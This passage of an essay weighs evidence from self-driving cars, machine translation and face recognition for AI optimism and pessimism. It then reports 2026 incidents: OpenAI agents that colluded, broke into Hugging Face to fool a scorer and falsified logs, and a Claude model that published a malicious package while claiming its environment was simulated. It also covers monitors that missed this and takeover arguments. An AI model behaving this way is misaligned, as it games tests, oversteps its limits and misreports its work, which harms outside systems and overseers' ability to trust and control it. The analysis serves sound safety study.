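Executives expected all this to happen much sooner. In 2016 Ford announced plans for a fully autonomous car, without a steering wheel, to be used in ride services by 2021. The same year John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2019 Musk promised more than a million robotaxis within about a year.

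Brooks keeps a list of twenty such predictions that he compiled around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. The list isn't a random sample, since executives with something to sell make bolder predictions than engineers do. It is still a reason to be cautious about forecasts from company heads, including Altman's prediction of a world with abundant intelligence.

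On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own dated predictions, which many readers thought gloomy. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared this prediction settled early. His reason was that Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, and he couldn't see the number growing fivefold in 2027. By November, Waymo was operating in 15 cities. It would have to add 35 more in a year to prove him wrong, so he will probably be right, but it has already grown faster than he expected.

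Another of his predictions was too pessimistic, at least on a plain reading. He had said that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. By the start of 2025 he admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it because people still help the cars.

### The people behind the driverless car

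Brooks describes three groups of helpers. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look at images from a stuck car and tell it, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers use an app called Honk to find cars that need attention and earn around $20 for a small job such as shutting a door a passenger left open. The companies don't publish how often remote staff step in. Brooks says people believe it is every few miles, but he gives no data. Waymo replies that remote staff give its software extra information in unusual situations. It also says outside auditors found that the arrangement follows good practice and that the cars are properly autonomous.

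Whether the software got occasional advice matters little for a passenger's safety, because the crash figures already include its effects. It matters much more for the claim that AI will make services cheap. Suppose a remote helper costs $30 an hour. If each helper can look after 30 cars, that adds $1 to the cost of an hour of driving, but if each can look after only three, it adds $10. This is why Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business makes money.

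The helpers can also become a weak point. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its software to treat a dark light as a stop sign, but in some cases to request confirmation from a person first. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that staff couldn't keep up. Stopped cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

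Waymo responded by updating its software so that the cars could act more decisively in a power cut. Brooks describes this as removing a safety check because there weren't enough people to carry it out. Hospitals face the same choice when they decide whether a doctor must read every AI draft, but Waymo made it after its safeguard had failed in public.

The Waymos failed together in the power cut because they ran the same software and relied on the same staff. Human drivers would also have coped badly, but in many different ways. Such a shared failure is hard to predict from an average crash rate, however low. Brooks asks what would happen after a large earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and the staff might be looking after themselves. But shared software also lets a successful repair reach every car within days, which is impossible with human drivers.

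### What each camp can fairly take from driving

Autonomous driving gives optimists their best evidence so far that people can put a potentially lethal machine into everyday use and end up safer than before. It supports LeCun's approach of learning by building, but only under regulation, which Andreessen and Sacks tend to resist. California issued and withdrew permits, and federal law required the crash reports that the IIHS relied on. We can't tell how careful the companies would have been without those rules, though Cruise's conduct is not encouraging.

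Autonomous driving gives less support to the promise of abundance. All of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 are less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in one year, and the cost of the human helpers is unknown.

Pessimists can point out that Waymo twice announced a repair and then saw the fault return, even though its engineers had full access to the software and every reason to fix it. They can also say that society could tolerate those failed repairs because each mistake was small and visible, and the company could park its cars. Waymo's record does not settle whether the same safeguards would work for more general AI systems. Bengio, who wants developers to obtain licences and prove that their systems are safe, could cite California's permits as a working example. But Waymo's injury figures are evidence against the view of pessimists who expected companies to spread a dangerous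 technology without regard for safety.

The missed forecasts and the 17 years between Google's first project and a service in 15 cities support the expectation of slow change, but a slow start doesn't guarantee slow growth later. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, and it drove twice as many in the first half of 2026. Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If it does, researchers at the IIHS will no longer be able to read every crash report by hand, and the public may know less about the cars' safety just as they become common.

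## Who gains and who loses when the system works? Machine translation and face recognition

Abundance requires the gains from AI to reach most people, but many pessimists expect a few companies and governments to keep them. Machine translation and face recognition are better tests of this disagreement than invented sentences in a transcript or robotaxis in a closed lane. Both technologies now do much of what their developers intended, whereas nobody wanted those other results. If a working system still leaves large groups worse off, better engineering alone won't help them. But if its benefits spread without planning, as Andreessen expects, that supports the optimists' fourth premise.

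### How good translation has become

Microsoft claimed human parity in translation two years after claiming it in speech recognition. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, and significantly better than amateurs recruited online. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) then found that raters preferred human translations to machine ones more strongly when comparing whole documents than when comparing isolated sentences. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. If a system calls a company "Northern Light" in the first paragraph and "Aurora" in the fourth, each sentence reads well, but the reader thinks there are two companies.

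The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, now tests systems on whole documents chosen to be hard. Raters mark the errors in each passage and score it from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included a human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16 pairs, and equalled or beat the human translation in 10. But the contest's professional translators don't revise their work as thoroughly as they would for a court or a publisher. Counting errors may also give too high a score to a story translation that is correct but lifeless.

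The results varied widely between languages:

| From English into | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Different people rated each language, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The human score for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, may be unfair because its raters agreed so little. But the systems often answered in Swahili, and the organisers judged their translations largely unusable. Bhojpuri, spoken by tens of millions of people in India and Nepal, is an encouraging exception despite having far less text to train on than Russian or Chinese.

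Automatic scores can hide such failures. For English into Egyptian Arabic, the contest's automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems had instead written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers, and automatic scores usually don't measure whether a translation is in the requested variety.

By 2026 the best systems seem to have roughly matched professional translators across the languages where raters could compare them. *In the Blind* (2026) analyses the human ratings of one set of machine translations from that year's contest. Those translations scored about six points below six of the strongest systems, and five or six below human translators. The comparison is indirect because the two gaps come from different passages. Systems still had trouble with context beyond the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents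 and 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots.

Developers are also working on languages with little training data. The Chinese company Tencent reports in *Hy-MT3* (2026) that its model's average score for translation between Chinese and 64 such languages rose from 63.9 to 91.5 in one generation. But two other AI models did the scoring, and automatic judges are least reliable in these languages. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, found that a training step that rewarded their model for higher scores from an automatic judge made it worse at several low-resource languages, because the judge was weak in them. They had to add another step to correct this. Tencent's model has probably improved a lot, but readers of those languages would have to confirm how much.

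Speakers of such languages are often the people who most need accurate translation. In 2023 the magazine *Rest of World* reported that an American court had rejected an Afghan refugee's asylum claim because her written application didn't match her interviews. A machine translation had changed "I" to "we". She had access to free translation, as optimists predicted, but an interpreter would have served her better.

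### What eBay's buyers and sellers gained

Machine translation became commercially valuable well before it matched professional translators. eBay introduced it in 2014, according to ITIF's *AI-driven machine translation increased eBay’s international trade by 18 percent* (2018). A shopper in Peru could search in Spanish and find a guitar pedal that someone in Ohio had listed in English.

eBay added languages at different times, as NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade* describes, and this created a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control sort people into something like a treatment group and a control group. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, could compare sales to countries whose language eBay had just added with sales to other countries on the same site. Suppose that American exports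 to Spanish-speaking countries rise from 100 to 120 after the change, while exports elsewhere rise from 100 to 108. The second group indicates what would have happened anyway, so the effect of translation is 120/108, or about 11%.

The economists' actual estimate was 10.9%. Brynjolfsson told SciTechDaily that, for the goods they studied, this was as large as the effect of making the world 26% smaller. The pattern of sales also fitted the explanation that translation had become easier. For instance, the effect was stronger for listings with longer titles, which are harder for foreign buyers to read.

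The figure calls for caution. It was 17.5% in the 2018 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and fell by more than a third before publication. eBay supplied the data, and at least one author disclosed a financial relationship in the working paper. More importantly, the study measured only exports through eBay. If the shopper in Peru would otherwise have bought the same pedal from another website, the sale added to eBay's exports but not to total trade. Still, the comparison between countries is strong evidence that translation caused people to buy things they would not otherwise have found.

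It is also one of the few cases in which an economist has measured the benefit of a language system on a large scale. The benefit came four years before Microsoft claimed parity, which was possible because a shopper only needs to recognise the right item. For this purpose, going from no translation to a rough one probably helped more than all the progress since.

### What translators lost

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, studied how machine translation affected workers. After Google released its translation service as a mobile app in 2010, Americans took it up faster in some places than in others. The study compared 695 local labour markets and found that translators' employment did worse where more people used Google Translate. Demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations fell too.

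A simple comparison of places could mislead, because an area where many people use the app may also have more immigrants or a different mix of industries. Frey and Llanos-Paredes therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects translators' jobs only by changing how many people use the app, and their result held up. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight rise in the use of Google Translate went with a 0.71% drop in the growth of translators' jobs, which added up to about 28,000 fewer posts.

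Those are mostly jobs that were never created, rather than dismissals. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only about 78,000 interpreters and translators in 2023, so if the estimate is right, the profession would have been over a third larger without the app.

An earlier study of the same profession by the data firm Lightcast, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), found that translation apps had not cut the number of job advertisements for language professionals, although employers increasingly wanted AI skills. This finding is compatible with the previous one, because the number of advertisements can hold steady while the profession grows more slowly than it otherwise would have. Many translators are also freelancers, and the work they lose when clients stop calling was never advertised.

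Recent evidence is worse for translators. In 2026 the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that their pay, relative to the American average, had declined since peaking around 2010, and that their numbers had begun to fall with the newer AI systems. The article argues that an inferior tool can hurt specialists long before it can replace them, because it takes some of the new work and makes the rest seem less valuable. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, though those who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

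Much of the remaining work is post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, so she makes $40 an hour. A client then offers her 5 cents a word to edit machine output. She has to edit 800 words an hour to earn as much as before. If she can manage only 600, her hourly pay falls to $30, while the client pays half as much per word. She could still earn more overall if lower prices brought in enough extra work to fill her idle days, but the fall in relative pay suggests that this hasn't happened for most translators.

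Employers may prefer post-editing for reasons other than price. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranked human post-editing 1.3 on average in the language pairs that included it, ahead of every machine, while human translation from scratch ranked 13.3. Human raters favored post-editing less clearly. According to *In the Blind*, they marked 0.81 errors per passage in post-edited work and 1.22 in translation from scratch, but slightly more *major* errors in the post-edited work (0.36 against 0.30). The passages were not all the same, so the difference in major errors may be due to chance. It could also arise if editors sometimes accept a fluent mistranslation, like the radiologists who trusted a wrong suggestion.

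Translators have fared much worse than radiologists. Radiologists spend most of their time on tasks other than reading images, while the job of many translators of written text consisted of producing that text.

### Comparing exports with jobs

A 10.9% rise in one website's exports and 28,000 missing jobs have no common unit, and neither figure includes the largest group of beneficiaries, people who would never have hired a translator. When a migrant uses machine translation to read a letter from her child's school, her gain doesn't appear in trade or employment statistics.

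Even if we could put everything in dollars, the total wouldn't show who gains and who loses. If translation software were worth $10 a year to each of 50 million people and cost each of 28,000 translators $10,000 a year, the gains would come to $500 million and the losses to $280 million. Users could compensate every translator in full and still be $220 million better off, which is why many economists would call the change an improvement. But nobody compensates the translators. Acemoglu and Johnson would expect this, because freelancers paid by the word have very little bargaining power.

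Machine translation therefore supports half of the optimists' fourth premise. Access spread across the world quickly and mostly for free, much as Andreessen predicted, though the quality is still poor in some languages. The income did not spread in the same way, and the people who wrote many of the translations used to train the systems are among those who lost most. Whether AI as a whole makes most people better off depends partly on how many occupations are affected the way translation was. A society can absorb losses in one small profession far more easily than in fifty large ones at once, because displaced translators can look for work that machines haven't yet made cheaper.

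### How accurate face recognition is

Face recognition uses the same kind of neural network as image classification. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also makes the software miss more true ones.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, has tested face recognition systems for over twenty years. In 2018 it reported that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. By 2025 the leading systems failed in only about 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people. Most of these searches used good pictures, such as police portraits, which are much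 easier to match than a blurred frame from a shop's ceiling camera.

Accuracy has also varied by race. NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Black people or two East Asian people as to confuse two white people. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any gap, so developers can fix this fault.

Even a tiny error rate can produce many wrong names in a large database. If the chance that the software confuses two strangers is one in a million, a phone that checks its owner's face will almost never open for a thief. But if police search ten million photographs for a man who isn't among them, they should expect about ten false matches:

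10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

All ten will look like him, because the software selected them for their resemblance. A witness who then sees one of them in a set of photographs may well pick the same wrong man.

### Arrests of the wrong person

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. Face recognition software had compared a poor image from the shop's camera with driving licences, and his expired licence was only the ninth-best match, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself then picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

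*The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after a face match, and most of the known victims are Black. Officers could have cleared most of them with basic checks, such as asking for an alibi. In a similar case in New York later that year, the victim described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall, but police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 and whose phone placed him about 12 miles away.

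Eight wrongful arrests are few compared with the many thousands of searches that police run, and eyewitnesses caused wrongful arrests long before computers did. But eight is a minimum, because many American police departments don't tell defendants that they used the software, and defendants who never learn of a search can't challenge it.

Detroit changed its rules when it settled with Robert Williams in 2024. Its officers may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a witness picking the same person from photographs. This is the kind of correction optimists expect, although it took four years and a lawsuit.

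British police had a way to reduce face recognition errors but stopped using it. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that a government-commissioned test of the software for searching the national police database had found false matches, at one setting, in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, but they reversed the change after the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14% and officers complained of losing leads.

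### When the match is correct

All these arrests are harm from error, where the system gives a wrong answer and somebody suffers for it. In harm by use, the system gives the right answer and someone uses it to hurt people. Greater accuracy reduces harm from error for any given number of searches, but it can increase harm by use, because a tool that reliably finds people is more useful to anyone who wants to find them for bad reasons.

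In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police correctly identified him, apparently with face recognition, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration.

China has gone further. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that police in the city of Sanmenxia had used face recognition to check 500,000 times in one month whether a resident was a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority. A more accurate system brings more Uyghurs to the attention of the police. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more face recognition after episodes of unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress protest. Good weather usually brings more protest, but this effect was weaker in places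 that had bought more of the technology. The firms that won these contracts went on to develop more commercial software, which the government's spending on repression helped to fund.

This is strong evidence for pessimists who worry about the concentration of power. It involves no loss of control, since the cameras did what their owners wanted. An optimist can point out that the same ability also serves good purposes. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result, many of people wanted for serious offences. Only ten of the system's roughly 2,000 alerts were false. Eight of those ten concerned Black people, which is disproportionate, but there are now so few false alerts that critics object mostly to the scanning itself, because millions of people who were not suspected of anything had to pass a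 police check to walk down a street.

Greater accuracy can also lead to more errors in total, because people use a system more when they trust it. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches a year and 5% of them point to the wrong person, which makes 50 wrong leads. It then buys software that is wrong in only 0.5% of searches, and officers trust it so much that they run 20,000 a year. There are now 100 wrong leads a year, twice as many, although each search is a tenth as likely to be wrong. Correct identifications have risen from 950 to 19,900. Whether that is good depends on whom the police are looking for, which accuracy tests cannot measure.

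Machine translation can also be used to harm people. A system that helps a Uyghur speaker read a form in Mandarin could also help an official who knows no Uyghur read her messages. So far, though, the documented harms of machine translation are mostly mistranslations and lost income. Lost income is a third kind of harm, which grows as the system improves, even if nobody uses it maliciously.

Engineers can reduce errors with better training data, and police can reduce them with a higher threshold or a rule like Detroit's, but only limits on what people may do with a correct answer can reduce harm by use. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Such a rule protects people only where courts can enforce it against the state. The European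 Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, but by then Russia had left the Council of Europe, which oversees compliance with the court's judgments.

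## Do specialised systems tell us anything about general ones?

A face recognition system can help a government persecute people, but it only compares faces. People who expect abundance or catastrophe are mostly thinking of general models, which can write, calculate and program, and can act on a computer for days when run as agents. The record of the four technologies is evidence about general models only if those models resemble the older systems in the ways that matter.

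Jerry Kaplan draws a conclusion about AI in general from a specialised system. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he notes that road accidents kill over a million people a year and says that self-driving vehicles could cut the toll by 80 to 90%. That is close to Waymo's injury figures, and Kaplan counts it as solid evidence that AI does more good than harm. The computer scientist Cal Newport also admires self-driving cars, but in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* he contrasts them with agents built on language models. He points out that no Tesla has ever started ignoring traffic laws to pursue goals of its own, while such agents have broken into other companies' computers. He blames the way companies build these agents. If he is right, the good behaviour of self-driving cars gives us no reason to expect the same of agents.

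### What the systems share

The case for continuity rests on how the systems improve. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on growing amounts of data in speech recognition, image processing, translation and language modelling, which means predicting text. In all four fields, the error followed a power law:

error = a × D^(−b)

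D is the amount of training data, and b sets how steeply the error falls. If b were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would halve the error, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. A system that got 20% wrong would get 10% wrong with ten times the data and 5% wrong with a hundred times. Better designs lowered a, which reduced the error at every amount of data, but they didn't seem to change b.

Predicting text is also the first stage in training chatbots and agents, so general models come from the same line of research. They have begun to take over specialised work too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well in the 2025 translation contest, is a general model that also writes programs. Driving is an exception so far, since Waymo's cars run software built for driving.

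All this suggests that success at the four tasks was an early sign of a much broader rise in ability. It has less bearing on whether developers can control AI. A power law predicts how many errors a model will make on a test, but a model that makes very few errors may still do something they didn't want once it can choose its own steps.

Training also differs in a way that affects control, because reinforcement learning rewards an agent for results without specifying how to achieve them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during one such training run, a model tried increasingly often to cheat by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of its surroundings, and that the training reinforced this. Newport's simpler explanation is that language models produce plausible text, and stealing the answers to a hacking test is a plausible plan, even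 though any junior engineer would know not to do it. That may explain where the idea comes from, but OpenAI's finding suggests that rewarding results made the model more likely to try it.

### Results in mathematics and computing

By 2026 general models had gone far beyond the four tasks. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discusses a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra. The counterexample was found with an AI model called Fable. Tao notes that mathematicians can verify it extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it.

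In October an OpenAI system refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of conditions that each link three yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination of n choices takes 2^n attempts, so each extra choice doubles the work. The hypothesis held that the work grows exponentially with any method, and researchers had used it to show that many other problems are hard.

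The same month, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Experts had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying the core of a single operating system.

These results fill a gap in the optimists' case, because AI found answers that nobody knew. They make Amodei's hope for much faster discovery more believable than it was in 2024. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and because most of the limits on Amodei's list hardly apply. The benefits also vary. Proofs about widely used software protect the people who use it, while it isn't clear who will gain from the refutation of the hypothesis, or when.

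A proof also makes control easier, because readers don't have to trust its author. They need to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, and a program can check the proof. Few other tasks allow such a complete check. An agent's ability to find a method nobody had thought of also becomes dangerous if that method involves using someone else's computers without permission.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

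In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

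Most of the agents joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers, as it first appeared. They had found a way to work out the answers within hours, but after reading a description of the test, they concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack did not raise their scores. The agents' aims and conclusions here refer to the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

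The agents' notes show that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined anyway. According to OpenAI, some refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

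### Four incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model kept writing in its notes that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

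Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, reading the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the exercise. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now says it relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it has agreed to give METR wide access for a separate investigation.

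### Where the comparison breaks down

When an image classifier can't make sense of a picture, it gives a wrong label or none, as Google's eye-screening system did in Thailand, and then it stops. An agent with an open-ended goal can keep looking for another way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that came up in the agents' messages, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

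(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

At least some of these exercises had no solution. The agents' persistence, which is useful on hard problems, did the most damage in those cases.

Errors can also be harder to see in general systems. Anyone with the recording can check a speech recogniser's transcript, though the gaps between accents show that people may go a long time without checking. The OpenAI agents tampered with the logs of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 logs they studied. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents' aim was to fool the scorer. Greenblatt's summary of the same investigation (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But the investigators could not rule out larger alterations that were harder to detect. Errors can also escape notice without any concealment. One of Anthropic's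 monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statement that nothing was real.

A speech recogniser processes a benchmark recording the same way as any other, so developers can at least trust that testing doesn't change its behaviour. They can't assume this about general models. Mythos 5, for example, was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The models took harmful actions only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show how often they would do harm if they recognised that their surroundings were real.

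The risk of an irreversible failure is harder to assess because no such failure has happened. Waymo can calculate an upper limit on its death rate because its cars keep driving and accumulating miles after a crash, but a loss of control over AI might happen only once. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. Bob knows the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour proves little about how he would rule the country.

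*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post by an alignment researcher, disputes the idea of a single threshold. In the discussion below the post, the researcher argues that there will be many AI systems, each a little more capable than the last and each with real work to do. If they were inclined to pursue their own goals, the researcher says, people would see increasingly large failures long before any system could take over. The researcher concedes that people might explain those failures away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". Critics in the same discussion reply that developers can improve their monitoring after every failure, but cannot repeat its final test, which comes only when an AI system really could take over.

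The incidents of 2026 fit the researcher's prediction that failures would grow where people could see them. But they can't show whether remedies that work on a system too weak to take over will still work on a stronger one. The critics have the stronger argument on that question, though they haven't shown that the remedies will fail.

### Warning shot or ordinary fault?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months earlier, she writes, the typical case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. By comparison, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months. She also thinks later groups may hide their activity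 better, so people may not get another warning this clear.

She is expressing alarm with her percentage, not measuring progress, because nobody knows how far there is to go. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Small damage so far is therefore little comfort, but it is also hard to tell from any one incident how close a disaster is.

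Other commentators blame bad engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice could have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of machines going rogue lets the company escape responsibility. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares such tests to removing a car's seat belts and airbags, crashing it, and concluding that cars are inherently unsafe.

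OpenAI's own tests give Hanania some support. The model's tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when researchers ran it with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Hanania's analogy with a car crash test also has a weakness, because a crash test stays inside the laboratory and these agents reached another company's systems.

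Khlaaf's criticism fits the chronology well. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. Waymo's school-bus and roadworks repairs failed in much the same way. But researchers say in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

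*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) gives a more historical version of the engineering view. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. An emergency response team was set up within weeks, and people learned from the accident how to prepare for deliberate attacks. But the team began with four part-time workers, and it took about 15 years to build a network of such teams that trusted one another. The article expresses doubt that we have that long this time. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems and that we should therefore consider redesigning or abandoning them.

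The two readings lead to different predictions about what companies can learn. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. They argue that AI companies instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding its cause. Anthropic's assessment partly supports this. The company found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, although its newer models show less of it and extra alignment training reduced it further. OpenAI got somewhat closer to a cause by tracing cheating to particular rewards and impossible exercises. It now rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.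 Companies can therefore find and correct some faults, but they understand their models far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

Kaplan's reading has held up less well. The day after the news broke, he wrote that the system had finished its assigned task and reported its results instead of setting its own goals. He was right that the trouble began with the task. But some agents later risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group, and others sought access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Unlike a speech recogniser, an agent can develop aims far from its instructions, and it can do so without becoming conscious or resenting people.

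### Which lessons carry over

The warning about distribution shift also applies to general models, and matters more for them. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four, which involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million. Yet in the simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 caused severe harm in about 80% of runs. The average over mostly harmless situations did not predict how the model would behave in the dangerous one, just as Waymo's good record on city streets did not predict how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes.

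The case for compulsory reporting also applies to general systems. Outsiders could judge Waymo partly because federal law required crash reports, whereas AI companies mostly choose what to disclose about their agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to systematically log incidents like the Hugging Face one and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst. METR's researchers had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies.

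Translation and face recognition show that a system can work as intended and still leave some people worse off. This applies to general systems as well as specialised ones. If anything, the risk could be greater with a general model, which could affect many occupations at once and give a government more ways to watch its citizens.

The reassuring evidence about control from the four technologies doesn't carry over to agents, which can choose their own steps and may recognise a test. Narayanan and Kapoor claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs, but this claim has to rest on evidence from agents themselves. That evidence is mixed so far. Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped the July attack, but Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. LeCun's method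 of learning from failures can still work for agents, but only while people notice the failures and can switch the system off afterwards.

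## What the two sides disagree about when they give numbers

Many people in this debate state their view of AI's dangers as a probability, from the 1% of Belrose and Pope to the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. If such a wide gap came from a disagreement about specific facts, new evidence should narrow it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, ran an experiment to find out which facts would matter most. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the experiment in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a version of which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

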